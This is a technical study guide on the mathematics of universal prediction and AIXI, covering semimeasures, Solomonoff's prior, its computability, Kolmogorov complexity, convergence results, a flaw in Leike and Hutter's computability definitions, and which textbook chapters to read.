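A probability measure on infinite binary sequences gives each string x the probability μ(x) that a sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1), because every sequence that begins with x continues with a 0 or a 1. A semimeasure ν relaxes both conditions:

ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

The difference ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1) is the semimeasure loss at x. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example in which the empty string has probability 1 and every nonempty string of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. This could be a source that tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to print anything, and if so prints fair random bits forever. The loss is ½ at the empty string and zero everywhere else.

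This picture works for every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that each such semimeasure comes from exactly one ordinary probability measure on the set of finite and infinite strings, in which the probability that the output is exactly x equals the loss at x. They discuss two interpretations of the loss. It could be the chance that the sequence ends, which some researchers treat as an agent's chance of death. Or it could be a gap in the prediction, in which case the semimeasure represents a family of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing probability differently.

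Solomonoff induction allows semimeasures that aren't measures because no program can list the estimable measures. Every lower semicomputable measure is estimable, so allowing all of them adds nothing to the class. The probabilities of all strings of the same length add up to 1, so we can bound μ(x) from above by subtracting the lower bounds for all the other strings of that length from 1. A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, since each comes from a randomised program that may stop printing. But no algorithm can determine which of those programs yield measures, as Wyeth and Hutter point out.

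Normalisation turns a semimeasure into a measure afterwards. Solomonoff's version sets the normalised probability of the empty string to 1 and then, at each string x, divides the probability among the possible next symbols in proportion to ν:

ν_norm(xa) = ν_norm(x) · ν(xa) / (ν(x0) + ν(x1)), where a is 0 or 1.

Suppose ν(x) = 0.40, ν(x0) = 0.10 and ν(x1) = 0.20. The loss at x is 0.10, and the unnormalised predictions for the next bit are 0.25 for a 0 and 0.50 for a 1. Normalisation changes them to ⅓ and ⅔ but keeps their ratio at one to two.

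### The universal prior and its predictions

Solomonoff's prior M uses a universal monotone Turing machine U, which reads its program and writes its output from left to right and cannot erase a symbol it has printed. M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when each bit of the program is a fair coin toss. It equals the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs p, of length l, that make U print output beginning with x, excluding any program that extends a shorter one in the sum.

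M is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs side by side and add a program's weight once it has printed x. M isn't a measure because some programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing more. These programs contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1).

To predict, we need the conditional probability M(x1)/M(x), the chance that the next bit is a 1 given that the sequence so far is x. The made-up numbers below show what can happen when we approximate this ratio.

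| Stage | Lower bound for M(x) | Lower bound for M(x1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Both lower bounds rise at every stage, but the ratio rises and then falls. At stage 3, the search adds 0.15 to the bound for M(x) and only 0.02 to the bound for M(x1), perhaps because it found several short programs that print x followed by a 0. So we can't use the ratio at any stage as a lower or upper bound for the true prediction.

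The ratios converge because both lower bounds converge and M(x) is never zero, so the prediction is limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* includes an error bound for quotients. Applied to M, it shows that if both approximations are within ε of the true values, and ε is smaller than M(x), then the ratio is off by less than 2ε/(M(x) − ε). If M(x) is 0.40 and ε is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.05. But M(x) shrinks as x gets longer, and once it is around a millionth, ε has to be far below a millionth for the bound to be useful. We also don't know ε, because we approximate M only from below.

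The numbers show only that one method fails to approximate the prediction from below. Leike and Hutter proved that every method fails, and the journal version of their two papers, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), replaces their proof with a much shorter one by Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose that the predictions were lower semicomputable. Starting from the empty string, we search for an extension after which M gives a 0 a probability above one half, and then append a 1. The search always succeeds, because a long enough run of 0s raises that probability above one half. Repeating this gives a computable infinite sequence in which M gives the next bit a probability below one half infinitely often. This is a contradiction, because on every computable sequence the probability M gives to the true next bit converges to 1.

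### Reading the table of priors

Leike and Hutter place four versions of the prior in the arithmetical hierarchy. In their table, a backslash means "but not in", so Σ1 \ Δ1 marks something that is Σ1 but not Δ1. Here are the same results in words:

| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
| Normalised M | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
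| Measure mixture | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |
| Normalised measure mixture | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |

The right-hand column, which matters more for prediction, shows that M and normalised M are equally hard to predict with, although the probabilities of whole strings are easier to approximate for M. Normalised M can't be lower semicomputable, because it is a measure and would then be estimable. It isn't estimable, by the same argument that shows M isn't computable, in which a program always picks the bit that is less likely under M. Leike and Hutter note that normalised M predicts just as well as M.

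The measure mixture is the variant of M that counts only programs with infinite output. To define it, we add up M(xy) over all strings y of length n and let n go to infinity. A program that prints x and ten more bits and then stops contributes to the sum up to n = 10, but not after that. For each n, we can approximate the sum from below, but the sums fall as n grows. A machine with oracle K can compute each sum to any precision, so it can approximate the measure mixture from above. The earlier reduction from a Π2 set shows that no ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the measure mixture's values. That reduction uses a specially built universal machine, and Leike and Hutter leave open whether the result holds for every universal machine.

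Normalising the measure mixture means dividing it by a constant, its value at the empty string, but no program has the exact value of that constant. Even with oracle K, we have only falling approximations of both the numerator and the denominator, so the approximation of the quotient can go up and down, just as it did for M(x1)/M(x) one level lower.

The measure mixture leaves out the hypotheses in M that fail to keep predicting, but having to identify them makes the mixture not limit computable. Normalising M also removes the loss of probability, and its predictions stay limit computable.

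### "Greater than" and "at least"

To place functions in the hierarchy, Leike and Hutter represent each function f by the set of pairs (x, q) where q is a rational number and f(x) > q. They call f Σn-, Πn- or Δn-computable if this set is Σn, Πn or Δn. They equate Σ1-computable with lower semicomputable, Π1-computable with upper semicomputable, Δ1-computable with computable, and Δ2-computable with limit computable. Cole Wyeth reports that the Π1-computable functions don't match the upper semicomputable functions, which he attributes to minor technical reasons.

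The Σ1 level is correct, because if approximations rise to f(x), a program can confirm that f(x) > q as soon as one of them exceeds q. If they fall to f(x), a program can confirm that f(x) < q in the same way, so the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) < q is Σ1. Its complement, the set with f(x) ≥ q, is therefore the one that must be Π1. For the set with f(x) > q to be Π1, a program would have to confirm that f(x) ≤ q even when f(x) = q, and it can't do that from approximations that fall towards q without reaching it.

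For example, let f(e) be 2⁻ˢ if program e halts on its own number after exactly s steps, and 0 if it never halts. To estimate f(e) to within 2⁻ⁿ, we run e for n steps. If it halts, we know f(e) exactly, and otherwise f(e) is below 2⁻ⁿ. So f is estimable, and therefore upper semicomputable. But f(e) > 0 exactly when e is in K, so the set of pairs (e, q) with f(e) > q is neither Π1 nor Δ1. By Leike and Hutter's definition, then, f is neither upper semicomputable nor computable.

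However, the function 1 − f does count as computable under that definition. For q below 1, the condition 1 − f(e) > q means that f(e) is less than the positive number 1 − q, which we can check by running e for long enough. For q at or above 1, the condition is false. This contradicts Leike and Hutter's lemma that the difference of two Δn-computable functions is also Δn-computable. The lemma is true for n = 1 if we replace "Δ1-computable" with "estimable".

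The problem also affects the second level. Let g(e) be 2⁻ᵐ if program e halts on exactly m inputs, and 0 if it halts on infinitely many. We can approximate g from above by starting at 1 and halving the value each time we find another input on which e halts, so g is upper semicomputable and therefore limit computable. But g(e) > 0 exactly when e halts on only finitely many inputs, which is a Σ2-complete condition and so isn't Δ2.

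| Kind of function | Pairs with f(x) > q | Pairs with f(x) ≥ q |
|---|---|---|
| Estimable | Σ1 | Π1 |
| Lower semicomputable | Σ1 | Π2 |
| Upper semicomputable | Σ2 | Π1 |
| Limit computable | Σ2 | Π2 |

The mistake is easy to make because it makes no difference for a single real number. If we fix x, the two sets differ by at most one fraction, and adding or removing one element never changes a set's level. It matters only when one program must handle infinitely many x and can't determine which of them produce a tie. Zheng and Weihrauch's hierarchy of real numbers, which *Computability of extender sets in multidimensional subshifts* (2024) describes, avoids the issue by counting alternating limits. Its Π1 numbers are those we can approximate from above. At each string, the value of the measure mixture is an infimum over n of a supremum over k of fractions, so it is a Π2 number in that hierarchy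 too.

Most results in the table of priors still hold if readers take Δ2 to mean that some program's guesses converge, and Πn to refer to "at least q". The formula that places the measure mixture in Π2 requires that for all n there is a k for which an approximation to the nth sum exceeds q. Like the formula for the best achievable value, it can also hold at equality, so the Π2 classification is justified only for "at least q". One of the two formulas for conditional M has the same problem. The negative results on the measure mixture are unaffected, because their proofs show directly that no program's guesses converge. Sterkenburg's printed proof also searches for a probability of "at least" one half, which a program can't confirm when the probability is exactly one half. Changing this to "more than" one half fixes the proof.

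The literature has only partly corrected the definition. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the definition has "greater than q", but the heading of the table below it has "at least q", which is right for the row on upper semicomputable functions and wrong for the row on lower semicomputable ones. The Leike and Hutter journal version keeps the definition, with a footnote extending the results to a slightly different one in Manlio Valenti's 2016 master's thesis. Wyeth and Hutter avoid the problem by defining semicomputable functions by their approximations. No corrected version of the whole hierarchy seems to be in print. Wyeth has said he is also correcting the connected results in the 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues. The book's website listed no errata as of April 2026.

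### Real numbers as inputs

So far, programs have taken strings as inputs and produced real numbers as outputs. Sometimes a program also needs real numbers as inputs, for example when it computes a new prediction from another predictor's probabilities. Computable analysis is the branch of computability theory that covers such programs, and Weihrauch's *Computable Analysis* is a standard textbook.

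A program can't read a whole real number, so it reads a name for it. Kusum uses Cauchy names, where a name for r is a function φ that gives, for each n, a fraction φ(n) within 2⁻ⁿ of r. A real number is computable if it has a computable name. Every number has many names, and a program that computes with real numbers has to give a correct answer whichever name it receives. In Kusum's paper, a program that consults a predictor's probabilities may get a different fraction each time it requests the same probability. In the proof, every answer is therefore stored and returned when the same request is repeated, so that the answers all belong to one name.

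If we represented real numbers by their decimal digits, even addition would not be computable. Suppose we want to add two numbers whose digits begin 0.333… and 0.666…. If these patterns continue forever, the sum is 1, which we can write as 0.999… or 1.000…. But a later digit might push the sum slightly below or above 1, so we can't safely output the first digit of the result while the patterns continue. With Cauchy names, we can compute the sum to within 2⁻ⁿ by asking for both numbers to within 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ and adding the two fractions.

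It follows that no program can decide from a name whether r > 0. If every fraction in the name is zero, then r is zero, and the program must answer "no" after reading finitely many of them. But some small positive number has a name that begins with the same fractions, so the program would answer "no" for that number too. The same reasoning shows that any computable function from real numbers to real numbers is continuous, and it gives a more general explanation of why ties make agents harder to compute.

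### The same ideas under different names

Different texts use different terms for much the same ideas. For example, *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026), an engineering paper, follows Zheng and Weihrauch in calling numbers we can approximate from below "left-computable".

| Source | Estimable | Lower semicomputable | Upper semicomputable | Limit computable |
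|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter, 2005 | estimable | enumerable | co-enumerable | approximable |
| Leike and Hutter | computable | lower semicomputable | upper semicomputable | limit computable |
| Kusum | computable | left c.e. for numbers, lower semicomputable for functions | approximable from above | limit computable |
| Downey and Hirschfeldt | computable | left-c.e. | right-c.e. | Δ2 |
| Zheng and Weihrauch | computable | left-computable | right-computable | Δ2 |

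Li and Vitányi also write "computable" where Hutter writes "estimable". Hutter reserves "recursive" for a stronger condition, that a program can output the function's values exactly as fractions. "Enumerable" is perhaps the most confusing term for a logician, who would use it for a set that a program can list. A semimeasure is enumerable if a program can list the pairs (x, q) for which its value at x exceeds q. "Approximable" on its own means limit computable, which is a much weaker condition than it sounds.

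"Universal semimeasure" can also mean several things. On the website for his 2005 book, Hutter distinguishes Solomonoff's M (equation 2.21 in the book), Levin's weighted mixture of semimeasures (2.26), and any enumerable semimeasure that dominates all the others (2.27). One semimeasure dominates another if it is everywhere at least some fixed positive multiple of the other.

### Which pages to read

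Li and Vitányi's chapter 4 is the main source, and Leike and Hutter rely on it for most of the facts about M that they don't prove. The needed parts are Definition 4.2.1, which defines semimeasures, and section 4.5 as far as Solomonoff's normalisation in 4.5.3. Section 4.5 includes Lemma 4.5.1, on why a lower semicomputable measure is estimable; Theorem 4.5.2, which Leike and Hutter cite for the lower semicomputability of M; and Lemma 4.5.3, on why M is neither computable nor a measure. The parts of chapter 4 on average-case complexity can be skipped. Definition 1.7.4, which covers semicomputable functions, is worth reading first. These numbers are from the 2008 edition and may differ in the fourth.

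Chapter 2 of Hutter's 2005 book covers the same ideas more briefly and in the order an AI researcher would want them. It is a reasonable substitute for readers who will take the standard facts on trust, and it helps any reader get used to the word "enumerable". Li and Vitányi's book is better for checking proofs. Another option is the second chapter of Sterkenburg's thesis, which covers the definition of the Solomonoff-Levin measure and its alternatives in only fourteen pages.

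Downey and Hirschfeldt's chapter 5 is about effective real numbers. Its opening sections, on left-c.e. numbers and real-valued functions, are useful for more practice with one-sided approximations. No target paper uses the rest of the chapter, which covers in depth the different ways of representing left-c.e. numbers.

Kusum's is the only target paper that depends on names, and its own definitions are enough to follow the proofs, so Weihrauch's book is useful but not needed. The chapters to read are those on naming systems and on the real numbers. They matter most to someone who wants to extend Kusum's results or repair the hierarchy for functions that take real numbers as inputs.

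## Kolmogorov complexity and universal prediction

Many proofs about universal agents use a weighted average of hypotheses in place of Solomonoff's M. Meulemans and colleagues, for example, number all the lower semicomputable semimeasures σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on, and define the mixture

ξ(x) = 2⁻ᴷ⁽¹⁾ σ₁(x) + 2⁻ᴷ⁽²⁾ σ₂(x) + 2⁻ᴷ⁽³⁾ σ₃(x) + …

Here K(i), the Kolmogorov complexity of the number i, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints i. M and ξ differ by at most a constant factor. To follow the proofs, a reader needs to know why these weights sum to at most one and why a mixture with such weights predicts well.

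### The length of the shortest program

The plain complexity C(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest binary program that makes a fixed universal machine U print x and halt. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because a program for it needs only a short loop and the number 10,000, which has 14 binary digits. Most strings have no such short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

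By the invariance theorem, the choice of U changes C(x) by at most a constant. If V is another universal machine, U can simulate it with some fixed program of c bits, so a description for V becomes a description for U that is c bits longer. c doesn't depend on x, but it can be large, so the phrase "a hypothesis with a 20-bit description" is meaningful only for a chosen machine.

No program can compute C. If one could, we could write a program that searches for a string of complexity greater than n and prints the first one it finds. That program would be about log₂ n bits long, plus a constant. For large n this is less than n, which contradicts the printed string having complexity greater than n. But we can approximate C(x) from above by dovetailing all programs and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. The same is true of K, so 2⁻ᴷ is lower semicomputable, and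 therefore so is ξ.

### Prefix-free programs and Kraft's inequality

A set of strings is prefix-free if no string in it is the beginning of another. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses the code 0 for a carrot, 10 for an apple and 11 for an orange. Someone who receives 10011 can read it only as apple, carrot, orange, even without marks between the words. If we choose each bit by tossing a fair coin, we get a carrot with probability ½, an apple with probability ¼ and an orange with probability ¼.

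By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all strings in a prefix-free set of binary strings, where l is the length of each string, is at most one. The proof uses an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, which begins with a given string of length l with probability 2⁻ˡ. The sequence can't begin with two different strings from the set, because the shorter would then be a prefix of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most one.

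The halting programs of a prefix machine form a prefix-free set, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on a universal prefix machine. Different strings have different shortest programs, all in the same prefix-free set, so by Kraft's inequality the weights 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ add up to at most one.

With plain complexity, the sum of 2^(−C(x)) over all strings x is infinite. A fixed program can copy its input to its output, so there is a constant c such that every string x of length n has C(x) ≤ n + c. The 2ⁿ strings of length n therefore contribute at least 2ⁿ · 2⁻ⁿ⁻ᶜ = 2⁻ᶜ to the sum, and this lower bound is the same for every n.

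Prefix-free programs need extra bits to mark where they end. One way to encode a string x is to write its length in binary with every digit doubled, then 01, then x itself. This adds 22 bits to a string of 1,000 bits. In general, K(x) is at most n + 2 log n plus a constant for a string x of length n.

### Dominance and the loss bound

Every term in the sum for ξ is nonnegative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term. If a hypothesis ν has weight w, then ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x) for every string x, which means that ξ multiplicatively dominates ν. A hypothesis with a 20-bit description has weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so ξ gives every string at least about a millionth of the probability that ν gives it.

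This guarantee is stronger than it sounds because it holds for strings of every length. To see what it implies for prediction, we measure errors by log loss. If a predictor gives probability p to the bit that actually comes next, its loss is −ln p. The loss is zero when p = 1 and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when p = ½.

Now let ν be a probability measure with a 20-bit description, and let x be any string of n bits.

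1. The product of ν's predictions for the successive bits of x is ν(x), so its total loss is −ln ν(x).
2. The product of ξ's predictions is ξ(x) divided by the probability ξ gives the empty string. That probability is at most one, so ξ's total loss is at most −ln ξ(x).
3. Since ξ(x) ≥ 2⁻²⁰ ν(x), we have −ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + 20 ln 2.
4. So ν can beat the mixture by at most 20 ln 2, about 13.9 nats, over the whole sequence.

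Over a million bits, this is an average of 0.000014 nats per bit. If ν predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, and the mixture can give the true next bit a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times, because each such prediction adds at least ln 2 to the mixture's loss. Using M instead of ξ increases the bound by a constant.

The mixture can't avoid some extra loss. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that every version of Solomonoff's predictor has some loss on a sequence of zeros, while a machine that prints only zeros has none.

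Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives the bound for any mixture and stresses that it holds on every sequence, whatever produced the data. Sterkenburg also notes that the bound does not guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge to the true bits whenever those of some hypothesis in it do. The bound limits how far the mixture can fall behind in total loss, but the mixture can lose at some positions what it gains at others.

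### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

For convergence, we assume that a computable probability measure μ generates the sequence. Then, with μ-probability one, the difference between M's probability for the next bit and μ's approaches zero. Successive bits needn't be independent, and their probabilities may change over time, as long as one program computes them all.

The proof starts from the loss bound, averaging M's extra loss over sequences drawn from a distribution μ that has a k-bit description. At each step, the expected extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ's prediction and M's, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least 2d², where d is the difference between the two predicted probabilities of a 0. The expected sum of 2d² over all steps is therefore at most k ln 2, plus a constant. Since this sum is finite,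 its terms must approach zero.

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this bound for the normalised predictions, with d² instead of 2d² and k ln √2 instead of k ln 2. For k = 20, and ignoring the constant, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 6.93. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so on average there are at most 693 such errors. But they can come at any time, so nobody can name a step after which no error will exceed 0.1.

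For a single computable sequence, the unsquared errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. The theorem applies only if μ is computable. Even then, it allows exceptional sequences of probability zero, and discussing which sequences those are requires the theory of Martin-Löf randomness.

### A rule for every second bit

In a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11 …, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A child would soon predict the even-numbered bits. But if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable distribution, the convergence theorem does not apply to this sequence.

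The loss bound also doesn't guarantee that M learns to predict the even bits. The hypothesis "odd bits are fair coin tosses, even bits are copies" has a short description, so M's total loss can't be much greater than that hypothesis's. But the hypothesis has a loss of ln 2 at every odd bit. If M's loss on the odd bits is lower than that, M can predict the even bits worse than the hypothesis does and still satisfy the bound.

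Hutter's 2005 book left open whether M learns such rules. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that normalised M learns all of them. Without normalisation, there is a sequence with repeated bits on which M's probability for the correct even bit doesn't converge to one.

The failure occurs because M loses probability to programs that stop printing. Lattimore and colleagues first build a string z after which M assigns nearly all its probability to the output ending there. They choose a number n, start with z empty, and approximate M from below. Whenever the approximation shows that M assigns one of the two continuations of z a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, they append the other bit to z. Each appended bit excludes more than 2⁻ⁿ of the total probability, so this can happen fewer than 2ⁿ times.

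Once z has stopped growing, each continuation has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. M(z) is much larger. A program that contains only n can carry out the whole construction, printing the bits of z as it goes, so M(z) is at least a constant times 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾. For n = 100, ignoring constants, M(z) is at least about 2⁻¹⁴, while the two continuations together have at most 2⁻⁹⁹. The program never detects that z has reached its final length, so it keeps searching and prints nothing more.

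Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings into one sequence and double every bit. A program that prints the beginning of the original sequence and stops can be turned into one that stops between the two copies of a bit. At infinitely many even positions, M therefore assigns at least a fixed positive probability to the sequence having ended, so the correct bit can't have a probability close to one.

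However, the probability M assigns to the correct bit always stays above some positive constant, while the probability it assigns to the wrong bit approaches zero, so picking the likelier bit is eventually right every time. Once normalisation removes the missing probability, the probability of the correct bit approaches one.

### Why normalised M learns the rule

Suppose the sequence so far is x and the rule fixes the next bit. Let xr be x followed by the right bit and xw be x followed by the wrong one. The proof compares M(xw) with M(xr).

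- The rule is a total computable function, so we can monitor the output of any program and cut it off at its first violation of the rule. Each program that prints xw then has exactly one finite output, like a program for a prefix machine. It follows that M(xw) is at most a constant times 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣʷ⁾.
- Reversing the last bit of a string changes K by at most a constant, so M(xw) is also at most a constant times 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣʳ⁾.
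- On any infinite sequence, 2⁻ᴷ of the first n bits becomes negligible compared with M of the same bits as n grows. So M(xw) becomes negligible compared with M(xr).

The first step also uses the coding theorem. If P is lower semicomputable and its values over all finite strings add up to at most one, then P(x) is at most a constant times 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾. M's values add up to more than one over strings of different lengths, so the theorem doesn't apply to M directly. Cutting the programs off makes it applicable.

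To check the proof, a reader needs to know Kraft's inequality, the coding theorem, and how a prefix machine differs from a monotone machine, whose output may keep growing. The printed proof ends with an error, giving the limit of the wrong bit's probability as one instead of zero.

The last of the three steps is a more serious problem, because Lattimore and colleagues cite it to a private communication from Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version. However, Bauwens and Kuznetsov now have a separate proof that the squared errors on the fixed bits have a finite sum, which implies convergence. Their proof uses a game in which one player gradually reveals M and the other builds a semimeasure that keeps to the pattern. A computable winning strategy for the second player produces a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which M must dominate.

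Their bound is far weaker than the one for computable sources. For a pattern with a k-bit program, it contains the factor 2²ᵏ, which is about a trillion for k = 20. If the pattern is a classifier with a limited running time, which labels each input separately, the bound is only slightly more than k³. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped to bound the sum of the unsquared errors by a constant times the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this is impossible, because for some patterns the sum can grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the sequence's length. They also expect M to fail on repeated bits for some choices of universal semimeasure but not others.

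### How the books compare

| Source | Plain and prefix complexity | Semimeasures on sequences | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Vitányi, chapters 2 to 5 | A chapter on each | Full | Full |
| Nies, chapter 2 | Short, with proofs | None | None |
| Downey and Hirschfeldt, chapters 3 and 4 | Very detailed | At the end of chapter 3 | None |
| Hutter, Quarel and Catt, chapters 2 and 3 | Introductory | Enough to define M | Full |

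Sections 2.1 and 2.2 of Nies are the quickest route to K, Kraft's inequality and the coding theorem. Section 2.2 also proves a converse to Kraft's inequality. If a program lists pairs of lengths and strings, and the lengths satisfy the inequality, then some prefix machine has a program of each listed length for the string paired with it. Nies calls this the machine existence theorem, and Downey and Hirschfeldt call it the KC theorem. Both books use it mainly to study random sequences, and a reader who wants to learn about prediction needs another source.

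Downey and Hirschfeldt's chapter 3 is a useful reference, especially for readers who will use the book for randomness anyway. Chapter 4 compares the different kinds of complexity, often to within very small error terms. None of the target papers requires that precision, so readers can skip the chapter.

The 2024 book by Hutter, Quarel and Catt is the best choice for a first reading, because chapter 3 goes straight from Bayesian mixtures to Solomonoff's predictor. Bauwens and Kuznetsov cite its Theorem 3.8.9 for the bound on a computable sequence. Hutter points out on *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page* that the book omits much of the more advanced work in his 2005 book.

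*Algorithmic Information Theory and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Shen, 2007) is a shorter set of free lecture notes on plain complexity, prefix complexity and their connection with Solomonoff's prior.

### Li and Vitányi, chapter by chapter

The section numbers below are from the third edition (2008), which most of the target papers cite.

| Chapter | Needed | Useful | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminaries | 1.7.1 to 1.7.3, 1.11.2 | 1.6 | 1.8, 1.9, 1.12 |
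| 2. Plain complexity | None | 2.1, 2.2 | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| 3. Prefix complexity | 3.1 | 3.3, 3.4 | 3.2, 3.7 to 3.9 |
| 4. Algorithmic probability | 4.2, 4.5 to 4.5.3 | 4.1, 4.3.1 to 4.3.4 | 4.4, 4.6 |
| 5. Inductive reasoning | 5.2.1, 5.2.2 | 5.1.3, 5.2.3 | 5.3 to 5.5 |
| 6. Incompressibility method | None | None | All |
| 7. Resource-bounded complexity | None | None | All |
| 8. Physics and information | None | None | All |

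The table omits Sections 3.5, 3.6 and 4.5.6 to 4.5.9 because they cover random strings and sequences, and a reader can judge them better alongside the books on randomness.

Section 1.11.2 covers Kraft's inequality, 3.1 defines K, and 5.2 contains the convergence theorem. The coding theorem, in 4.3.4, is merely useful by this standard, but readers of newer work will meet it often. For example, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses it in a proof about the robustness of learned approximations to Solomonoff's predictor.

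Li and Vitányi's course plans are a good guide to what a reader can skip, with one exception. The front matter outlines a one-semester course on learning and prediction that leaves out section 4.5.3, on normalisation, and a star marks the section as material a reader can omit at first. It is still worth reading for anyone who wants to understand the selected-bits result.

Chapter 6 uses the fact that most strings have no short description to prove theorems in combinatorics and the analysis of algorithms. Chapter 7 limits the time or memory that programs may use, whereas the target papers allow unlimited computation, but it is worth knowing about for readers who want to make prediction practical. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes an efficient version of Solomonoff's method that works if one can feasibly estimate time-bounded complexity. Chapter 8 covers thermodynamics,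 reversible computers and distances between objects, which readers of the target papers don't need in order to understand universal agents.

The publisher calls the book self-contained. Hutter considers it an excellent introduction, though he says it does require computability theory, which he suggests learning first from Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman's textbook on automata. His advice is safer for someone studying alone, because chapter 1 reviews computability as briefly as a reference work would.

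Reviewers praise Li and Vitányi's book highly but say less about studying it without a teacher. A catalogue entry quotes David Stork, who calls it a "careful and clear introduction to a subtle and deep field", and Uspensky and Shen, who in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* include both students and top authorities among its readers. The judges who gave it a textbook award in 2020 admired how naturally each theorem follows from earlier ones. A reader who starts in the middle will therefore often lack something from an earlier chapter, which is a reason to follow a planned selection of sections.

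The exercises are the best feature for self-study. Each has a difficulty rating from 00, which a reader can answer at once, to 50, an open research problem. An exercise rated 20 takes an hour or two. Solutions or references follow in the comments. Many exercises summarize whole research papers, so it is sensible to stop at about 20 on a first reading. One exception is exercise 4.5.6, which asks for the string z from the selected-bits proof and comes with a sketch of the solution.

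## The universal agent: Hutter's two books and Leike's thesis

An agent's actions can affect what it observes next, whereas Solomonoff's predictor can't influence the sequence it predicts. AIXI therefore needs a version of the universal mixture that takes actions as inputs, and a rule for choosing actions. The new mixture is still lower semicomputable, like M. The choice rule takes the agent further from computable. How much further depends on how we define the value of an action, which Hutter's 2005 book and Leike's thesis do differently.

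### Histories, environments and the choice rule

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every history. Leike and Hutter assume there are only finitely many actions and percepts.

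An environment ν assigns a probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) to each sequence of percepts, given the actions. It must be chronological, which means that a percept can't depend on later actions. It may also lose probability, as a semimeasure does, and we can picture this as a chance that the environment ends. The hypotheses of AIXI are all the lower semicomputable environments of this kind, and its universal mixture is

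ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

where the sum is over all of them and the weights w(ν), usually 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾, add up to at most one.

Actions are only inputs to ν, which assigns them no probability. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ξ is therefore not a semimeasure if we read it as a function of the whole history. If there are two actions, appending either one to a history leaves the probability unchanged, so the two continuations together have twice the probability of the history.

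The agent also needs to weigh early rewards against late ones. A discount function gives the reward at step t a weight γₜ. The total weight of step t and all later steps, written Γₜ, must be finite. The usual choice is γₜ = γᵗ for a fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight, so an agent that plans only that far ahead loses at most 1% of the value.

The optimal value V*(ha) is the highest expected discounted reward any policy can get after history h and action a, divided by Γₜ to keep it between 0 and 1. We calculate it up to some final step by working backwards, averaging over percepts and taking the maximum over actions at each step. AIXI takes an action a that maximizes V*(ha), calculated with ξ as the environment.

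Leike and Hutter compare AIXI with two agents that know their environment. AINU is optimal in a given lower semicomputable environment ν, and AIMU is optimal in a given environment μ where the probabilities of the next percept always sum to one. AIXI is a special case of AINU because the environment it is optimal in, ξ, is lower semicomputable.

### Two definitions of value

Suppose a policy has reached history h at time t. Its recursive value is

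V(h) = [γₜ·E(rₜ) + γₜ₊₁·E(rₜ₊₁) + …] / Γₜ,

where E(rₘ) is the expected reward at step m, and the reward counts as 0 if the environment has ended by then. Its iterative value is

W(h) = the limit, as m grows, of E[(γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · Sₘ] / Γₜ,

where Sₘ is 1 if the environment is still running at step m and 0 otherwise. The iterative value ignores every reward from a run that eventually ends. These letters follow *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, and Leike and Hutter's AIXI paper has them the other way round.

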